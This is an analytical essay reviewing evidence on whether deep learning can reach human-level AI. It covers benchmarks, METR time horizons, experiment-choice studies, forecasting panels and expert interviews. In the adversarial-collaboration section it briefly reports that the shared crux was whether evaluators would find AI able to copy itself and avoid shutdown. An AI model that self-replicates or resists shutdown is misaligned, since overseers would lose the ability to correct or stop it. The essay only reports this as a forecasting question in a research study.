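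*FlowBench* (2026) offers more indirect evidence. People and AI models viewed a scene and answered a question about the result of an imagined motion. Some questions were about relations, such as which object would be closer, and others about thresholds, such as how many objects would be near a certain point.

| | Relations | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 94.2% | 85.6% |
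| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), low effort | 89.5% | 80.6% |

People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. People answered 84% of questions correctly when the motion left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when the motion changed it. On the changed questions about depth order, people scored 54%, and every error was the answer that had been correct before the motion.

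The scores slightly support the optimists, because causal models are used partly to imagine a change and work out its consequences. But a system can do this using only geometry, without representing what makes things move, so *FlowBench* does not test whether networks build compressed, explanatory models. People have causal models and still gave many wrong answers, so a few wrong answers about imagined changes are weak evidence that a network lacks one.

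### Evidence on planning

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. They timed experts on a set of tasks and ran the models on the same ones. The best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

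The growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, which are mostly in software, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

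Performance outside the tests may be much worse. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach those extrapolated lengths in about a year and a half. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening.

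Models also did badly when METR gave them tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

Overall the evidence still favours the optimists, because a system as bad at planning as Chollet found the algorithms of 2017 probably couldn't finish a day's programming. But a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how far ahead the model plans. A model can complete some long tasks without much planning, because they consist of many short steps and each mistake produces an error message. Cremer also asked whether complex environments would be *sufficient* for planning to develop. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many plans, before they practise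 on tasks, so their success doesn't show that an environment alone would have been enough.

### Evidence on intervention

Running experiments is the clearest form of learning by intervention, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose them. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. They compared each model with the best expert on each task:

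compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed) ÷ (computing time the model needed to reach the same score)

If an expert needs 40 hours and a model reaches the same result in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The models were better scientists only in some respects. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models. Those models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

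Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. None of the 540 official submissions from models contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' official submissions. This makes the result weaker evidence for the pessimistic view that models lack insight.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests how well AI models experiment in simulated settings, such as a hunt for a counterfeit coin. On its frontier tier, the model Sol solved 71 of 84 problems, close to the 79 solved by a reference solver. A weaker model, Flash, solved 32, and a third with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved 7. The two weaker models also both attempted a larger set of problems. They ran similar numbers of experiments on it, but Flash succeeded 3.9 times as often, so it must have chosen its experiments better or learned more from them.

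Flash did much worse on long problems. In group testing, where one test covers several items at once, its success rate fell from 96% to 6% between the second-longest and the longest version. The individual stages were no harder, but the earliest records no longer fit into the text the model could consult. Interviewees had named continual learning as a limitation, and this failure looks like a consequence of that limitation, since a system that learned from each result as it arrived would rely less on the old records.

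Cremer asked whether deep learning will both support and require intervention in "a complex, real environment". *TasteVal* provides fairly strong evidence that it will support intervention, though the environment in that study is a computer, where experiments are quick and mistakes do little harm. A chemistry laboratory would be a harder test. Neither study shows whether intervention is required. To find out, researchers would have to compare systems that learned by acting with otherwise similar systems that learned only from recorded data. But Newsroom America's report on METR attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which suggests that acting helps a great deal.

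### Whether today's systems are still deep learning

All this evidence comes from systems that differ from those of 2019. Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on a large scale and let them run programs, search the internet and call on other models. Cremer warned about this kind of shift, and her definition may no longer cover these systems.

Reinforcement learning fits her definition. It may seem not to, because a reward such as "the proof is correct" is not differentiable: a slightly different proof is not slightly more correct. But the training procedure only needs to differentiate the network. In the simplest version, it changes the network's numbers in the direction

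∇J = E[R · ∇log π(a)]

where J is the average reward, π(a) is the probability that the network gives to an action, R is the reward that follows, and E stands for an average over many attempts. Actions that earn more than usual become more likely. Cremer also mentions deep reinforcement learning in her own suggestions for experiments, so she evidently meant to include it.

Systems that use tools are harder to classify. A proof checker like Lean is a symbolic program that people wrote by hand, and training a network to use it doesn't change the checker. A network and a proof checker together are therefore not an end-to-end system in Cremer's sense. They could still count as HLMI, because her definition allows several algorithms working together. A pessimist who always thought deep learning needed help from symbolic AI could cite the computer-checked proofs in support.

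It would be a small point, though, because the checker can reject a bad proof but cannot find a good one, and interviewees thought deep learning could not find proofs. Hand-built help seems to matter little in some of the other results too. In *FlowBench*, the leading models had no special module for geometry and still did better than people. To check whether their division of labour had affected the scores, Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84), although it still had the use of a computer. Researchers could separate the network's contribution from that of its tools by running the same tests with and without the tools, provided that optimists and pessimists agreed beforehand on which tools count as part of deep learning.

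## Interviews compared with surveys and forecasting panels

Cremer's main complaint about surveys was that they give figures without reasons. But there is a good mathematical argument for the figures: when many people forecast the same thing, their errors partly cancel. Let x₁ to xₙ be the forecasts, m their average and t the true value. Then

(m − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²

The left side is the squared error of the average forecast. On the right, the first term is the individuals' average squared error, and the second is the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree.

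Suppose three experts think an advance will take 10, 30 and 80 years, and it actually takes 50. The average forecast is 40, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, which average 966.7. The difference between 966.7 and 100 is 866.7, which is the variance of the forecasts.

Because a variance is never negative, the average can't do worse by this measure than the experts typically do. Wide disagreement is a reason to ask experts for their arguments, as Cremer did, but it also makes picking one expert and ignoring the rest riskier.

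Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If the advance takes 150 years, all three experts guessed too low. Their squared errors average 12,966.7, and the squared error of their average forecast is 12,100, lower by the same 866.7 as before.

### How well averages have done

Another advantage of numerical forecasts is that researchers can score them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

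The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of this at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%, so no average of the two forecasts could have been higher than 8.6%.

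Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the scores also can't be used to decide whom to believe about the distant future.

### Turning the interviews into a map

A date for HLMI doesn't tell anyone which advances to watch for in the meantime. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone propose a method for finding them:

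1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to some important event.
2. Have the experts draw an arrow from each milestone to any others that it would help bring about.
3. Look for milestones that have many outgoing arrows, or that block the way to an important one.

Milestones that pass the third step are called "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone turned the limitations from the 25 interviews into milestones, drew the arrows and picked three canaries.

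| Canary | Meaning | Abilities it might unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding | Building abstract representations from separate, reusable parts | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing, recognising and reusing knowledge | Continual learning, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Causal reasoning |

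The graph is more useful to a researcher than a median date, but it doesn't represent expert opinion, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves. They call the result "far from definitive". In the full method, a varied group of experts would draw the graph, argue about it and vote if they couldn't agree. Cremer and Whittlestone hope that "the wisdom of crowds" will improve the graph, so their method, like surveys and forecasting panels, relies partly on the argument for combining opinions.

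AI's recent success in mathematics shows how hard such a map is to test. The map has an arrow from variable binding to mathematical reasoning, so progress on variable binding should have come first and given a warning. But the arrow means only that variable binding helps with mathematical reasoning, so it could be correct even if networks learned to prove theorems without variable binding. Cremer and Whittlestone also allow for a stricter arrow, which means that the first ability is necessary for the second. If the arrow were of that kind, the proofs would show either that networks can bind variables or that the map is wrong.

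Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend that AI companies use causal mapping, the general name for this technique, to study how risks interact. They write that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" the three canaries, although these were only an illustration. They also note that a causal map usually doesn't give likelihoods.

For likelihoods, Koessler and Schuett recommend the Delphi technique even more strongly. Experts independently give forecasts and reasons, read each other's anonymous answers, and then revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts, this is usually more accurate than a plain average. There is very little evidence about long-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett cite one study, in which participants correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur over 30 years.

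### Measuring whether a question is a crux

Researchers need probability estimates to find out whether one of Cremer's five questions is a crux. For example, an optimist might give deep learning an 80% chance of leading to HLMI and a pessimist might give it 20%, while both agree on a test of whether networks build causal models.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that networks pass the test | 80% | 20% | |
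| Chance of HLMI, before the test | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Chance of HLMI if networks pass | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Chance of HLMI if networks fail | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

These answers are consistent. For example, the optimist's current 80% equals 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%. Either test result would narrow the gap by 15 points, because it would surprise one of them, and that person's estimate would move more than the other's. If they had agreed on how likely networks were to pass, they could not have expected the gap to narrow, because people who reason consistently can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. A good crux is therefore a question that matters to both sides and on which they expect different answers. Cremer's five questions may well qualify, but nobody can check without the experts' probabilities.

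In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of measurement for a different dispute, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their disagreement. The participants were 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "skeptics", most of them superforecasters.

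For eight weeks the two groups read, argued and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk.

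The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will converge once they understand each other's reasons. The institute links much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. Skeptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, while concerned participants had more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

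But the dispute was about risk, not the limits of deep learning. The groups almost agreed on the question closest to Cremer's. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups disagreed about what would happen after that. Disputes about abstraction or planning may be easier to resolve, because researchers can run experiments on today's systems.

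Scholars in other fields report more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Respondents were judging their own open-mindedness, so the true figure for changed beliefs may be lower.

### Surveys that ask for reasons

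Surveys can now include experts' reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts and explain them in writing. The explanations average 92 words, far less than someone can say in an hour's interview, but the panel has more than 13 times as many experts as Cremer's study.

One question shows how much the explanations add. In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. The median expert said 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, was proved in November 2026, before the earlier of those dates.

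The 10% looks like a bad underestimate of AI, and for some experts it was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts with low forecasts often argued that current language models could not make the required conceptual breakthroughs, and several thought AI would need entirely new architectures. Most of those with high forecasts expected incremental improvements to be enough. Cremer had recorded a very similar disagreement more than five years earlier.

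But many experts with low forecasts also pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award. Someone could therefore give a low forecast for 2027 while thinking highly of AI. The proof is strong evidence against the first group's argument but no evidence against the second's. The median doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

The panel has also tried something like Cremer and Whittlestone's combination of interviews and surveys. The institute asked panelists to name AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. It then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question about what percentage of the expert panel would consider each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

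Forecasting other people's opinions is confusing, though. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* that panelists had been predicting what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. A panelist who was certain that 23% would choose it, and that most would choose another, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its wording.

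Murphy and colleagues also found that 51% of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecasts covered a wide range of questions, so the split may be different for deep learning. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any study that sorts people into two sides, because an expert who thinks an outcome could plausibly go either way may give a good argument for each.

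The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises the panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that can beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

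These dates are not directly comparable with the 2016 survey's because the definitions differ. Definitions vary even within the institute's article, where a footnote sets a higher standard of beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. An interviewer can at least ask people which definition they have in mind.

The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is close to Cremer's question about limitations. Another forecast from the same survey soon looked too cautious. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

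Surveys can even identify the source of a disagreement without asking for written reasons. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for economic forecasts both in general and assuming rapid AI progress. If experts still disagree when they all assume rapid progress, the pace of progress cannot be the whole explanation. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone's claim that surveys "cannot tell us why experts disagree" is therefore too strong, though it fits surveys that ask only for dates.

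### Interviews that ask for evidence

Interviews have also improved. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research. When a researcher made a prediction, they often asked what evidence would change that person's mind, and 22 of the transcripts include discussion of such evidence or of milestones to watch for.

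Some answers were specific enough to check. One researcher suggested a system that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Another was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours and thought it might take five more doublings. METR's November 2026 figure of up to 27 hours is a little over half a doubling short of that. Fifteen participants also distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn later found that the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which bears directly on that expectation.

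The study shares some of Cremer's weaknesses. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and one author developed the categories alone. People who name evidence in advance also may not change their minds when it arrives. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested this in language models by asking them which questions their forecasts would depend on, then comparing many forecasts of the same event to see where the reasoning differed. The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. People may be better at this than models, but an interviewer shouldn't assume so.

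Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. To explain the difference, participants suggested that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, that academics earn respect by criticising, and that companies have investors to impress.

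By contrast, the expert panel found little difference between professions. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Both results could be right, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at five leading AI companies, too few to show much about those companies. The panel is better evidence of how common each view is across these professions, while the interviews better explain why a researcher at an AI company and a professor might disagree about the same results.

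### Which method to use

Anyone planning around a date or a probability should use a combined forecast from a panel with a record of accuracy and compare it with a simple trend. For AI, they should also allow for faster progress than the panel expects, since panels have more often underestimated it.

Someone choosing what to research should start with interviews. A survey writer can ask about variable binding only after someone has suggested it matters, and open-ended conversation is a good way to find such suggestions. A survey can then measure how widely experts accept them.

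Researchers need both interviews and forecasts to find out whether an experiment would settle a dispute. They could interview optimists and pessimists until the two groups agree on a test, then ask each person how likely each result is and what they would believe after seeing it. Cremer's research agenda covers the first step. The forecasts would show, before anyone paid for the experiment, whether it was likely to change anyone's mind.
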